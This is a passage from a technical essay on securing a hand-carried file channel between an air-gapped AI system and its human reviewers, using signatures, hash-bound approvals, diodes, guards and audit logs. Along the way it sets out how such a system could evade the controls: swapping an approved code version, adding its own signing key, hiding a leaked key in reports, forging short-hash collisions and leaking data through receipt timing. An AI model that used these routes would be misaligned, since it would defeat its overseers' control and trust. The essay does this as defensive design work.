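The software then signs the manifest with the reviewer's secret key. This one signature protects every file on the stick. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they update the hash in the manifest to match, the signature no longer matches.

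On the isolated computer, a checking program verifies the signature with the reviewer's public key, then checks the other entries and the hashes. It passes the files to the AI system only after these checks. It holds back anything the manifest doesn't list, such as a file that malicious software added to the stick after the reviewer signed.

The checking program stores the highest sequence number it has accepted from each reviewer. If the carrier delivers number 40 a second time, the program rejects it even though the signature is valid. The numbers also fix the earlier problem of "continue" and "stop" arriving in the wrong order. If "stop" is number 42 and arrives on Tuesday, the program rejects "continue", number 41, when it arrives on Wednesday.

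Dates are less reliable, because an isolated computer has no network to correct its clock. If the clock runs slow, or the AI system can change it, an expired approval may become valid again. Sequence numbers can also fail if staff restore the computer from a backup, because the remembered number returns to its earlier value and old approvals pass again. Staff should keep the number somewhere that a restore doesn't overwrite.

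A signature can't help the receiver notice a file that never arrives, because the receiver has nothing to check. The receiver can detect a file missing from the stick by checking the manifest, and a missing stick by a jump in the numbering from 42 to 44. However, the jump appears only when 44 arrives, so a carrier who withholds everything from 43 onwards leaves no jump. The two sides can agree to send a signed manifest on every trip, even when it lists no files, so that a missing one is noticeable the same day. The receiver still can't detect the absence of a file that the sender never listed.

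### Approving version 3, installing version 4

The AI system sends out version 3 of a code change at 17:00 on Monday. Overnight it finds a mistake and writes version 4, which replaces version 3 in the folder that the install script uses. A reviewer reads and approves version 3 on Tuesday, and the approval reaches the locked room at 17:00. If the form contains only "approved", the script installs version 4, which no reviewer has seen, even though everyone has been honest and the signature is valid.

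If an approval contains the hash of version 3, it doesn't work for version 4. The script hashes the file it is about to install, gets a different value and stops. Version 4 then goes out for review on the next trip. A version number would be weaker protection, because the system could change a line and leave the "3" at the top of the file.

The reviewer's software has to compute the hash from the file the reviewer opened. If it copies the hash from the AI system's covering report, the report could contain the hash of a different version, and the reviewer would approve a file they had never seen.

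An approval of a code change should also include the hash of the existing program, or the hash of the complete program after the change. The effect of a code change depends on the program it modifies, so if that program changes after the review, the approved lines may do something different.

### Checking outside the model

If a language model checks whether a return file is genuine by reading it, any injection in the file reaches the model before the check is finished. The file might also contain the words "signature verified", and the model might treat them as proof. A model can't reliably do the calculation needed to verify a signature, because hashing even a short file takes thousands of exact steps and one error gives a completely different value. The model could call a program to do the calculation, but whether the program runs and what gets reported would still depend on the model.

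An ordinary program that runs first avoids these problems, because it treats every file the same way and staff can test it with forged files before relying on it. *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025), from IANA, which manages the top level of the internet's naming system, describes software that does similar checks on requests for digital signatures. The software confirms that a request has the right form and that its dates are neither past nor too far in the future. It also compares the request with its last response, so a request that doesn't follow from the previous exchange fails. The manifest links messages in much the same way, by identifying the message being answered.

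The checking program also has to read untrusted data, so Bratus's warning about software that looks for a signature inside a file applies to it. The designer can reduce the risk by keeping the signature in a separate file of fixed size (64 bytes for the common method Ed25519). The program can then verify the signature before it interprets any entry in the manifest.

The AI system must not be able to edit the checking program, its list of public keys or the sequence number it stores. If the AI system could add a public key to the list, it could sign its own approvals. The strongest arrangement is to run the program on a separate small computer that the carrier plugs the stick into. The AI system can read that computer's output but can't change anything on it.

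Verifying who wrote a file does not settle how much authority the file has. The owners still have to decide what each reviewer may approve, and the software has to pass those decisions on to the model. The model should treat anything unverified as information rather than instructions.

### Who holds the secret keys

A reviewer's secret key should never be on the stick or in the locked room. The safest place for it is a small hardware device that makes signatures internally and doesn't release the key. Malicious software on the reviewer's computer can't copy the key, but it can still use the device to sign something while the device is plugged in. Some devices sign only when the owner presses a button, which limits the software to one signature per press.

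If someone steals the device, another reviewer has to cancel its key, and the cancellation has to travel with the carrier. Suppose the owner discovers the theft at 17:05. The cancellation and any approval the thief has signed will both arrive at 09:00 the next morning, perhaps on the same stick, so the checking program should process cancellations first. If the thief is the carrier, the cancellation may never arrive, and the reviewers will have to telephone the people who run the room.

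Each reviewer also needs a separate key. If five reviewers share one, a valid signature doesn't show which of them signed the file, and replacing a stolen key interrupts all five.

The reviewers need the same protection for outbound files, since a forger could send them a reassuring report that the AI system never wrote. The host, the computer that runs the AI system, should sign these files with a key that the model can't access. A model with the key could sign a second version of an old report and backdate it. It could also leak the key, which at 32 bytes would be easy to hide in a long report, and anyone who found it could sign forged reports.

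The host's software collects the files from one outbound folder, numbers them, writes the manifest and signs it. The signature shows that the files came from that computer, but not that the model wrote them, because another program or an administrator may also be able to write to the folder. It also isn't evidence that a report is true.

The OpenAI models that found ways out of virtual machines show that the host may not be safe from the system it runs. A separate signing device would keep such a system from taking the key, but a system that controlled the host could still get the device to sign false files. The device can at least number every signature itself, which makes it harder to sign a file and later conceal it. The host's key should also not be able to approve anything, so that taking over the host doesn't give the system a reviewer's authority.

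The Australian Signals Directorate requires a release authority's signature before a file can leave a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. Staff verify the signature during the manual export, so they can catch a file that someone changed after the review. For an AI system, both this signature and the host's are useful, because the host's shows where the file came from and the release authority's shows that someone allowed it out.

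The Directorate's chapter on data transfers has no matching rule for imports, but signatures are even more necessary on return files when an AI system acts on them. The chapter also makes people accountable for the transfers they perform, so a carrier can't pass all responsibility to whoever signed the file.

### Exchanging the first key

A signature can't prove that the first public key is genuine, because the receiver needs that key to check any signature. A carrier who delivers the first key could replace it with their own. They could then open every return file, change it and sign it again, and all the checks would pass.

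A trust anchor is a key that a system accepts without proof from another key. *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, explains that people working outside the system that relies on the key decide to trust it. In the example, the simplest way to do this is for the reviewers to visit the locked room before work starts. They bring their public keys on a disc, and the staff who run the room load them. Both sides then read out the hashes and compare them with copies they brought separately. The reviewers take the host's public key home and check it in the same way.

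If they can't visit, they can send the public keys with the carrier and compare hashes by telephone. Software can now imitate a familiar voice, so the staff should call the reviewers on a number they already have. Public keys don't have to be secret, so it does no harm if the carrier or anyone else overhears the call.

### How the internet's root key is used

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS, the internet's address-lookup service, so a computer can check that nobody forged the answer it received. The signatures depend on one another in a chain, with a single key at the top for the root zone, which lists where to find .com, .org and the other top-level domains.

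Verisign, an American company, holds the key that signs the root zone's records and changes it every three months. ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates internet names and runs IANA, holds the more important key signing key, which is used only to sign the list of valid keys. Every quarter, IANA's staff bring this key out of storage at a witnessed ceremony.

Duane Wessels of Verisign explains in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) that, a month or two before a ceremony, Verisign puts the public keys for the next quarter in a request file and sends it securely to IANA. The October 2022 edition of IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* also requires IANA's staff to check the file's hash with Verisign by another route, such as a telephone call.

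IANA keeps the secret key in hardware security modules, which are larger versions of the reviewer's signing device. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) notes that the operators' rules allow devices that meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. The modules are in one safe, and the smart cards that activate them are in locked deposit boxes in another. No one may hold the combinations to both safes. Each box needs two keys, one from the ceremony administrator and one from a crypto officer, a volunteer from the technical community with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. Each of the two sites has seven crypto officers.

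At the ceremony, the administrator takes a laptop from the safe and starts it from a read-only DVD. The crypto officers' cards activate the security module. Someone then plugs in a USB stick with Verisign's request, and the signing program checks the file and displays its SHA-256 hash as 64 characters and as 32 words.

A Verisign representative shows proof of identity and employment, then reads out the 32 words for the request that Verisign sent, while the others compare them with the words on the screen. If all the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

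The comparison is strong because the words come from two copies of the file. Verisign kept one and the other arrived on the stick, so if an attacker changes only the copy on the stick, the two sides' words won't match. The proof of employment also matters, because a stranger could read out the hash of a forged request.

The program writes the signed response to a USB stick, and a member of IANA's security staff takes it away. IANA usually sends the response to Verisign the next day, and Verisign checks it again before using it. The response contains signatures for nine successive periods of about ten days, and each signature is valid for 21 days. Verisign can therefore run the root zone for three months without access to ICANN's key, and a stolen response soon becomes useless.

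An internal witness attests that the staff followed the procedure, and outside witnesses, including auditors, can watch. IANA publishes the records online. *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), which covers the ceremony of 12 November 2026, has footage from three cameras, the script with the participants' notes, the signing logs and a copy of the laptop's operating system with its hash.

Ceremonies sometimes depart from the script. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, described one ceremony as the first without a departure in the officer's two years in the role. The departures don't seem to have amounted to failures, since IANA (2026) reported that the root key audit for the period ending in November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row with no exceptions.

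A ceremony like this would be impractical twice a day for a USB stick. Under IANA's procedure, the signing software can replace the spoken comparison if it can trace the request to the previous one. In the locked room, people could likewise compare hashes aloud for the first keys and for key changes, while the checking program handles daily traffic.

### Why all 32 words matter

A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and the PGP Word List gives a word for each of the 256 values a byte can have. The first two words in Wessels's example are "ringbolt" and "sardonic". The words alternate between two and three syllables, starting with two, so a listener can hear if the reader skips one. CircleID's copy of the article has "leanup" where Verisign's own copy has "cleanup", a copying error that is easy to spot because "leanup" isn't on the list.

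Reading only four words would be quicker, but four words have only about 4.3 billion possible values (32 bits). A forger could take a harmful file and keep changing something unimportant, such as the spacing, until its four words matched those of the real file. That would take about 4.3 billion tries on average, or roughly seven minutes at ten million tries a second. Comparing only the first two and last two of the 32 words is no safer, because the forger can ignore the other 28.

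The AI system's job would be even easier, because it writes the file that the reviewers approve. It could make 65,536 versions of a harmless code change and 65,536 versions of a harmful one, which gives 4.3 billion possible pairs. The chance that the two versions in at least one pair share a 32-bit code is about 63%. The system would send the harmless version from that pair for review, and the approval would also be valid for the harmful one.

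At ten million hashes a second, making both sets would take about a hundredth of a second. With the full 256 bits, the same method would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ versions of each file and would take roughly 2 × 10²⁴ years at that speed. Software should always compare the full hash, and people comparing hashes by voice should read all 32 words, which takes less than a minute.

### Changing the root key in 2026

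IANA replaced the DNS root's key signing key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, though ICANN was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems.

The new key had been public for 21 months by then. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives three ways a computer that checks DNS signatures can get it. Its operator can download a signed file from IANA, its software supplier can include the key in an update, or the computer can get the key automatically by watching for a new one signed with the old one.

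Under the automatic method, a computer waits at least 30 days before it accepts a new key. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the rule, which is meant to ensure that the computer first receives at least two valid sets of keys containing the new one. IANA published the new root key on 11 January 2025 and expected these computers to trust it from 10 February.

A waiting period would also make sense for a new reviewer's key. If a thief uses a stolen key to sign a new one, the wait gives the real owner time to notice and cancel both. The host would need to list each waiting key in its outbound manifests, or the reviewers might never hear of it. With two trips a day, a one-week wait gives them up to 14 chances to see the list.

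After the change, computers that didn't have the new key could no longer validate the root zone. The locked room could have a similar problem if the reviewers' old keys expired before the checking program accepted the new ones. The program would reject every return file, including one sent to fix the problem, and someone would have to go to the room and repeat the first exchange. A period when both the old and new keys work prevents this. IANA plans to revoke the old root key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March.

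IANA also prepared in case the change failed. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) in February and *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) in April covered the second and third quarters. On 12 August, staff signed for the quarter of the change, producing four sets of signatures according to the logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026): one to go ahead, one to postpone the change and two to back out. Verisign could therefore have returned to the old key without waiting for another ceremony.

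Reviewers could save a day in a similar way by signing two answers, one to use if a test passes and another if it fails. But an unused approval is still valid, and someone could deliver it. For extra responses made during disaster recovery, IANA requires staff to encrypt digital copies and seal physical ones in tamper-evident bags. In the example, the reviewers could also give both answers the same sequence number, so the checking program accepts whichever arrives first and rejects the other.

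IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires destroying every copy of a secret key at the end of the key's life. Staff also destroyed two old security modules at each site in 2026 and posted certificates as evidence. A reviewer who leaves should hand back the signing device, and the remaining reviewers should cancel its key.

### When the signature is valid but the approval is bad

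A valid signature shows which key signed a file, but not whether the reviewer read it. A study by He and colleagues found that typical reviewers approved about twice as many code changes without comment as before, and signing software would have produced a valid signature for each of those approvals. Likewise, reading out 32 words at the root ceremony proves that the request is the one Verisign sent, but the words would still match if an attacker had put a bad key in the request at Verisign.

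A signature also doesn't show that the reviewer was free to refuse. A manager can insist on an approval, or a criminal can threaten the person who holds the signing device. IANA's crypto officers are harder for ICANN to pressure because they work elsewhere and aren't contractually obliged to perform the role. A company could similarly have someone from outside sign its most important approvals. It could also require two signatures, so that pressuring one person wouldn't be enough.

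Malicious software that hides the real code change from a reviewer can also send that change's hash to the signing device, so the reviewer presses the button without knowing what they are signing. A second reviewer can help by opening the file on a different computer and reading out the hash before either of them signs. But if both computers get their software from the same supplier, one bad update could deceive both reviewers.

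The same doubt applies to the computer that does the checking. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014) has the administrator compute the hash of the laptop's startup DVD and read it aloud four digits at a time. A witness writes down all 64 digits, and others can compare them with the value from an earlier ceremony. But a tampered-with laptop could display the expected digits whatever was on the disc. Hashing the disc on an unrelated computer before the ceremony is safer, and staff could do the same with the disc that starts the checking program in the locked room.

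## Is a person a better gate than a one-way link or an automatic filter?

Once signed manifests can prove who wrote a file and that nobody has changed it, the carrier's job is mostly to move the file. A cable could do that faster and can't be bribed, so a site needs some other reason to keep using a person.

The usual reason for using a person is that nothing crosses unless someone chooses to carry it. A person can also move only a limited amount in a day, can stop to ask about a strange request, and leaves no connection open overnight for an attacker to use.

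The missing connection is a real advantage, since it slows down an attacker who needs many attempts.

Carrying files by hand limits volume much less than it seems to. A 64 GB stick that makes two round trips a day moves as much data in each direction as a 12-megabit-per-second line running day and night. Only a rule about file sizes would restrict the volume, and a machine can enforce that rule as well as a person can.

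People can also carry a USB stick deliberately without knowing everything on it, as the embassy staff who carried GoldenJackal's hidden programs did. The remaining reason to use a person is that they might notice something odd and ask about it. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who carry files for an AI system, but two experiments tested something fairly similar.

### Sticks dropped on a campus

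In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues describe how eight students dropped 297 USB sticks around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in April 2015. Some sticks were plain, some had keys or a return address attached, and some had a label reading "Confidential" or "Final Exam Solutions". Every file on them was a web page that loaded a picture from the researchers' server, so the researchers could tell when someone opened a file.

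Finders opened files on 135 sticks, or 45%. The first opening came within six minutes of the drop, and half came within seven hours. People picked up 290 sticks, so the paper puts the success rate of such an attack between 45% and 98%. The upper figure should be about 86%, because finders returned 36 sticks that nobody had connected to a computer.

Of the 62 finders who answered a survey, 42 said they wanted to return the stick to its owner. Most took no precautions. Ten scanned the files for viruses, and five used a computer they didn't mind losing, including one who "sacrificed a university computer". The finders knew roughly as much about computers and security as other people on campus.

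The finders were students and staff, none of whom had a job that involved carrying files. A carrier uses sticks issued by the site and can easily learn the rule against plugging in any others. The study doesn't show how often a trained carrier would break that rule. But most of the finders were trying to help someone, and employers look for helpfulness in a carrier. If someone left a stick labelled "locked room, urgent" in the reviewers' building, a carrier might well take it to the locked room.

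The results apply more directly to a carrier who loses a stick, because a stranger may well open it. People opened 29% of the sticks with a return address and 45% of the plain ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A site can encrypt its sticks and put a return address on them at almost no cost.

A version of this attack that security companies call ClickFix relies on copying and pasting. A web page shows a fake error message, or a fake test that the visitor is human, and tells the visitor to paste a command into their computer. The page may already have put the command on the clipboard, so the visitor can run it without reading it. Someone who carries text between a chat window and an isolated machine pastes all day, so a useful rule is to paste only into the answer file and never into a window that runs commands.

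### Approving commands without reading them

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

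Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, a filter in which a language model decides whether each command may run, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

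The filter blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the filter would have allowed. Using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product that includes the filter, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a reviewer who will have to repair the damage probably reads more carefully. However, the planted commands were easy to recognise, and a harmful function in the middle of a long code change would be harder to spot.

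Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A carrier who finds the scanning computer slow may be just as tempted to skip it.

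Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. The 39% is the most encouraging figure for human review. Users may reject a plan only because they dislike it, but they must at least have looked at it. With two deliveries a day, reviewers make a few large decisions, which is more like approving plans than approving single commands. This advantage disappears if the AI system puts forty separate requests for approval in one file.

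### Making people more reliable

One remedy is to limit how much each reviewer handles in a day. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the filter's rate stayed the same. People who approve quickly also get through more requests, so tiredness may not explain all of the decline. Even if it does, a reviewer who always stopped early in a session would still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

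The limit should cover the number of decisions as well as the amount of reading, because a reviewer can approve fifty one-line changes in a few minutes. A site could allow each reviewer ten decisions a day and have the AI system combine related changes into a single decision.

A site can also measure its reviewers the way Anthropic measured its testers, by occasionally giving them a harmful code change that the site has prepared. The test change must not exist in the locked room, so that if a reviewer approves it, the approval contains the hash of a file the script doesn't have, and nothing happens. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, but not when.

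Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous changes would together catch about 25% if they judged independently. Matching the filter would take about fifteen such reviewers. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they often read the same misleading report and each may assume that the other has checked the difficult part.

Two-person handling, in which two carriers stay with the stick for the whole trip, protects better against dishonesty than against inattention. An attacker has to bribe both carriers, or one of them has to deceive the other. ICANN uses the same idea when it requires keys from two people to open a deposit box. Two-person handling also doubles the staff time. At fourteen half-hour round trips a week, one carrier spends seven hours walking, and two spend fourteen hours between them.

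Signatures and encryption are cheaper than a second carrier and already prevent much of the same harm. A signature exposes a changed file, and encryption keeps the carrier from reading or copying the contents. The second carrier mainly helps against someone who deliberately delays or "loses" a stick, so a site could use two carriers only for key changes and for files it can't encrypt.

Making the carrier and the release authority different people usually helps more, and it needs no extra trips. The release authority decides what may cross and signs the manifest, and the carrier takes the sealed result across. The release authority then can't deliver an unrecorded file without the carrier, who has no power to approve one.

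However, this separation weakens part of the original case for using a person. Carriers who can read the files can leak them, but without reading them they can't question an odd one. The release authority has to do the questioning, at a desk, with time to read. The site then has a careful human reader, who doesn't have to be the person carrying the files.

### Why one diode can't carry a review

A data diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No software error can reverse the flow of data, because the hardware to send it the other way isn't there.

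Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, call sending without receipts "blind write-up", in which the sender never learns whether a message arrived. Sending each file three times helps against random errors. If one copy in 100 is lost, all three are lost only about once in a million files. Resending doesn't help if the receiving computer is switched off.

In a review, both sides send more than receipts. The AI system sends out a code change, the reviewers send back comments, the system sends out a corrected version, and the reviewers send back an approval. A one-way link out of the locked room can carry both versions of the code but neither reply, and one into the room can carry the replies but leaves the reviewers with no code to read.

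One diode is enough when the user sits beside the isolated machine. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose an AI terminal that receives data by broadcast or through a diode, computes everything locally and cannot send anything back. They argue formally that it is secure against a defined set of attackers, and have filed a provisional patent application. The user can read the answers on the terminal, but the terminal could not send them to reviewers in another building.

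Two diodes in opposite directions, as in the system Dave built, make the exchange possible again, but together they form a two-way connection. A malicious program that enters through one diode can send its results out through the other, and repeat this every few minutes instead of twice a day. The site can still inspect each direction separately, which is easier than inspecting a single link that carries data both ways at once.

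A diode can also replace the carrier in one direction only. If the diode points out of the locked room and the carrier still brings the answers in, a question written at 09:30 reaches the reviewers at once. An answer ready by 17:00 arrives 7.5 hours after the question was written, instead of 23.5. Each exchange uses one trip rather than two, so the maximum rises from seven exchanges a week to 14. Pointing the diode inwards and carrying the questions out saves about as much time.

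A site that holds valuable model weights should point the diode inwards and have reports carried out by hand. An outward diode running at one gigabit per second could carry 1 TB of weights out of the room in a little over two hours, compared with eight days by memory stick. If forged approvals are the greater concern, the diode should point outwards.

### How the Pump sends receipts

The Pump, the device mentioned earlier that delays its receipts at random, carries messages from a less secret system, called Low, to a more secret one, called High. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed it to avoid opening a full return path from High to Low. The Pump holds each message in a buffer until High collects it, and sends Low a receipt once the message is in the buffer. It passes no messages from High back to Low.

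Without the random delay, the timing of the receipts could leak information. Suppose a malicious program on High stops collecting messages until the buffer is full. From then on, Low gets a receipt only when High removes a message and makes room for another, so the program controls the timing. If the fastest receipt takes 10 milliseconds, the program can make a receipt take 10 milliseconds to signal a 0 and 20 to signal a 1. By Kang and Moskowitz's formula, this code carries about 69 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under four seconds. Using longer delays for extra symbols brings the rate close to 100 bits a second.

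The random delay blurs this signal. The Pump sets the average delay so that Low gets receipts about as fast as High has recently been collecting messages. In honest use this barely reduces throughput, since sending faster would only fill the buffer. If High slows down to signal, the average delay rises and later receipts arrive more slowly, so each bit takes longer to send.

The random delay has no fixed upper limit. If it were capped at 50 milliseconds, High could signal to Low by waiting longer than that, because any longer delay would have to be deliberate.

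Kang and Moskowitz estimate that the maximum leak is inversely proportional to the size of the buffer. A buffer with room for 100 messages would cut a leak of 100 bits a second to at most one bit a second, so leaking the key would take minutes instead of seconds. This assumes that the Pump averages over at least 100 of High's recent collections. They did not fully analyse an attack in which High signals by shifting the average itself, so for that attack the bound rests on their judgement rather than a complete proof.

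Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck report in *The Pump* that the laboratory finished a hardware version of the design in January 2004, that about 60 were in use, and that it cost US Defense Department customers $3,000.

If the locked room holds secret weights, the room is High and the reviewers are Low. The Pump could then deliver the reviewers' return files and confirm each delivery, though the receipt would mean only that the Pump had stored the file. The system's own reports would need another route, because they go from High to Low, a direction that Kang and Moskowitz leave out of their design.

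### What a guard can judge

A guard can carry those reports, because it inspects each item and can work in both directions. It checks each file in seconds and applies the same rules to every file. But it keeps the two sides connected, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the guard can exploit it at any time. It is also limited to fixed rules, which can confirm that an approval form has three valid fields but not that a code change is harmless.

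Anthropic's filter is designed to judge meaning, and Anthropic has published its error rates. In tests, an earlier version mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

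In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but treated the user's words as consent to more than they covered. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A filter that reads reviewers' comments could similarly treat "fine once the second test passes" as approval before the test has passed. This is another reason to record approvals in a form with an exact hash.

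The filter reads the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations or the documents Claude has read. Neither Claude's arguments nor instructions planted in those documents can therefore reach it. A guard checking code at the locked room could be improved in the same way, by judging each change without reading the AI system's covering report.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and prompts a person, or shuts down if nobody is there to respond. Shutting down suits a locked room better, because the nearest reviewer may be a day away.

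Results on prompt injection are harder to credit to the filter. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no filter, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models.

A gateway can also remove hidden signals without recognising them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes one for AI data centres, where devices on every cable would compute hashes of all the data entering or leaving. An inspector could later ask for the data behind any hash. Hashes can't reveal a message hidden in the timing of the data, so the gateway would erase timing signals, along with messages hidden in the technical headers that networks add. The design also avoids any processor that both the data centre's owner and the inspector would have to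 trust, whereas the Pump works only if its users trust it.

### RAND's secure data centre

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published by the policy research organisation RAND on 4 August 2026, proposes combining several of these measures in one building. The design is for inference, which means running an already trained model. It aims to protect the model's weights and algorithms, and the data people send to it, from the most capable government attackers.

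The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes to fix the direction of traffic between them. Information that has to pass between parts follows protocols that engineers have verified with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. RAND also wants each component to have as few features as possible, because any feature could contain a flaw.

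RAND acknowledges that such a facility's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says the technology already exists but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so there are no results from a working facility yet.

The fixed software would be a problem in the invented example, where the AI system's whole job is to change a program in the same room, because each approved change would alter software that the proofs may depend on. RAND's design seems to suit a model that answers questions much better than one that changes the software around it.

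### Choosing between the four

In the table below, "person with guard" means that a carrier takes the files across and a guard checks them at each end, so the air gap remains. The delays for a person come from the invented example, and the costs are rough judgements.

| Option | Delay | Volume | Two-way use | Main failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | About 8 to 32 hours for an answer | Up to 128 GB a day each way, but far less if someone reads it all | Yes | Carries or approves something harmful without noticing | Little equipment, but staff time every day |
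| Diode | Seconds | As much as the link can carry | No | Loses files without the sender knowing, and passes harmful ones | Hardware, plus software at both ends |
| Guard | Seconds to minutes | As much as it can check | Yes | Passes harmful files that fit its rules, or has a flaw that attackers can reach at any time | A device, plus skilled staff to maintain its rules |
| Person with guard | The same as a person, plus a wait for any file the guard rejects | The same as a person | Yes | The person trusts the guard and stops checking | Staff time, two guards and their upkeep |

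For an AI system whose reviewers can wait a day, using a person to carry files and a guard to check them looks like the best choice. The air gap denies attackers a live connection, and the guard handles the repetitive checking that people do badly. A site that needs answers within minutes can't use a carrier and has to accept the risks of a guard on a live link.

If a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% checks 10,000 harmless items first, a person has only about 40 of them to review. But a reviewer who reads only what the filter flags will never see what it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and a site can do the same by sending every change that is hard to undo to a reviewer, whether or not the filter flags it.

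## How is the channel audited, and what does an audit miss?

Signatures, guards and reviewers are used to check a file before or while it crosses the gap. In an audit, someone who took no part in the transfers goes through the records afterwards to find out whether each file was allowed to cross and arrived unchanged. It is much harder to establish from records whether anyone understood the file.

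### What the log holds

The Australian Signals Directorate wants a transfer log to answer six questions: who authorised the transfer, what data moved, where it came from or went, when, why and how. The rule applies to every system, including non-classified ones. In the locked room, the entry for the code change that left on a Monday afternoon might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Release authority B authorised it, and carrier C took it |
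| What | Code change, version 3, with its hash |
| Where | From locked-room computer 1 to the scanning computer in the reviewers' building |
| When | Left at 17:00 on 2 November 2026, arrived at 17:12 |
| Why | Review before installation |
| How | Write-once disc number 84 |

The Directorate's "who" is the person who authorised the transfer. A hand-carried channel needs the carrier's name too, because either person could be responsible for a missing file. The "why" helps an auditor spot a transfer that makes no sense, such as a 40 GB file sent out as a "weekly summary".

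Staff must verify part of the log at least once a month, or all of it for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. The Directorate doesn't say how large the partial check must be. It wants these checks to reveal people who abuse their transfer privileges, and unusual patterns that may mean someone is bringing in malicious code or taking out secrets. An auditor who only reads the log can find blank fields and transfers at odd hours, but to find a false entry, the auditor must compare it with something else, such as the disc itself or the other side's log.

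A carrier who fills in a notebook after each trip will sometimes forget. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways companies' AI systems fall short of EU rules, and counts manual logging as one of them. It also calls for each entry to be linked to the version of the AI system that was running. That would help in the locked room, because reports written before and after a model upgrade come from different systems. Software on the scanning computer could fill in most of the table when someone inserts a disc, leaving only the reason for a person to type.

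### What to record about a decision

"Reviewer A approved version 3" is a poor record of a decision, because an auditor also needs to know whether A had the right to approve it and what A had seen.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, warn that audit logs may list every call an AI agent made without recording which authority permitted it. In their proposed design, which they have not tested, no one can delegate more authority than they have, and the records preserve each step. Suppose reviewer A may approve only changes to test files and asks a colleague, D, to cover a week's holiday. D can then approve only changes to test files, and only for that week. The log should include the delegation, its limits and its end date.

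The record has to show what authority A had on the day of the decision, because an auditor who checks the staff list six months later may find that A has left or changed jobs. The site can keep dated copies of its list of who may approve what, and put the hash of the current copy in each entry.

An approval should also identify everything the reviewer had in front of them, including the AI system's covering report and the test results. Suppose version 3 turns out to delete customer records. If the AI system reported that all the tests had passed when one had failed, it misled the reviewer. If it mentioned the failure on the second page of its report, the reviewer missed or ignored it. Without the report, an auditor can't tell which happened, and the two problems need different remedies.

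Companies often have less evidence of human oversight than they think. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, says that teams asked to prove oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what they have authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, whom they alert, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An auditor should look at refusals as well as approvals. If a site has 200 approvals and no refusals, the auditor should find out whether anyone has ever tried to refuse, although the AI system may just be very good.

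### Forty files out, thirty-nine in

Comparing two logs kept by different people is called reconciliation. In the example, software in the locked room records each file that leaves, and software in the reviewers' building records each file that arrives. After a week, the first log lists 40 files and the second lists 39.

The auditor matches the two lists by hash. Thirty-nine hashes appear on both, and one file is unaccounted for. It may have left at 17:00 on the last day and been entered in the second log after midnight, or it may be in quarantine. It may also have had the same name as another file, so that one overwrote the other when someone copied them from the disc. If none of these explanations fits, the auditor checks the disc. If the file is there, the mistake was probably made in the reviewers' building. Otherwise the file was lost earlier, or the locked room's software recorded it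 before the copying failed.

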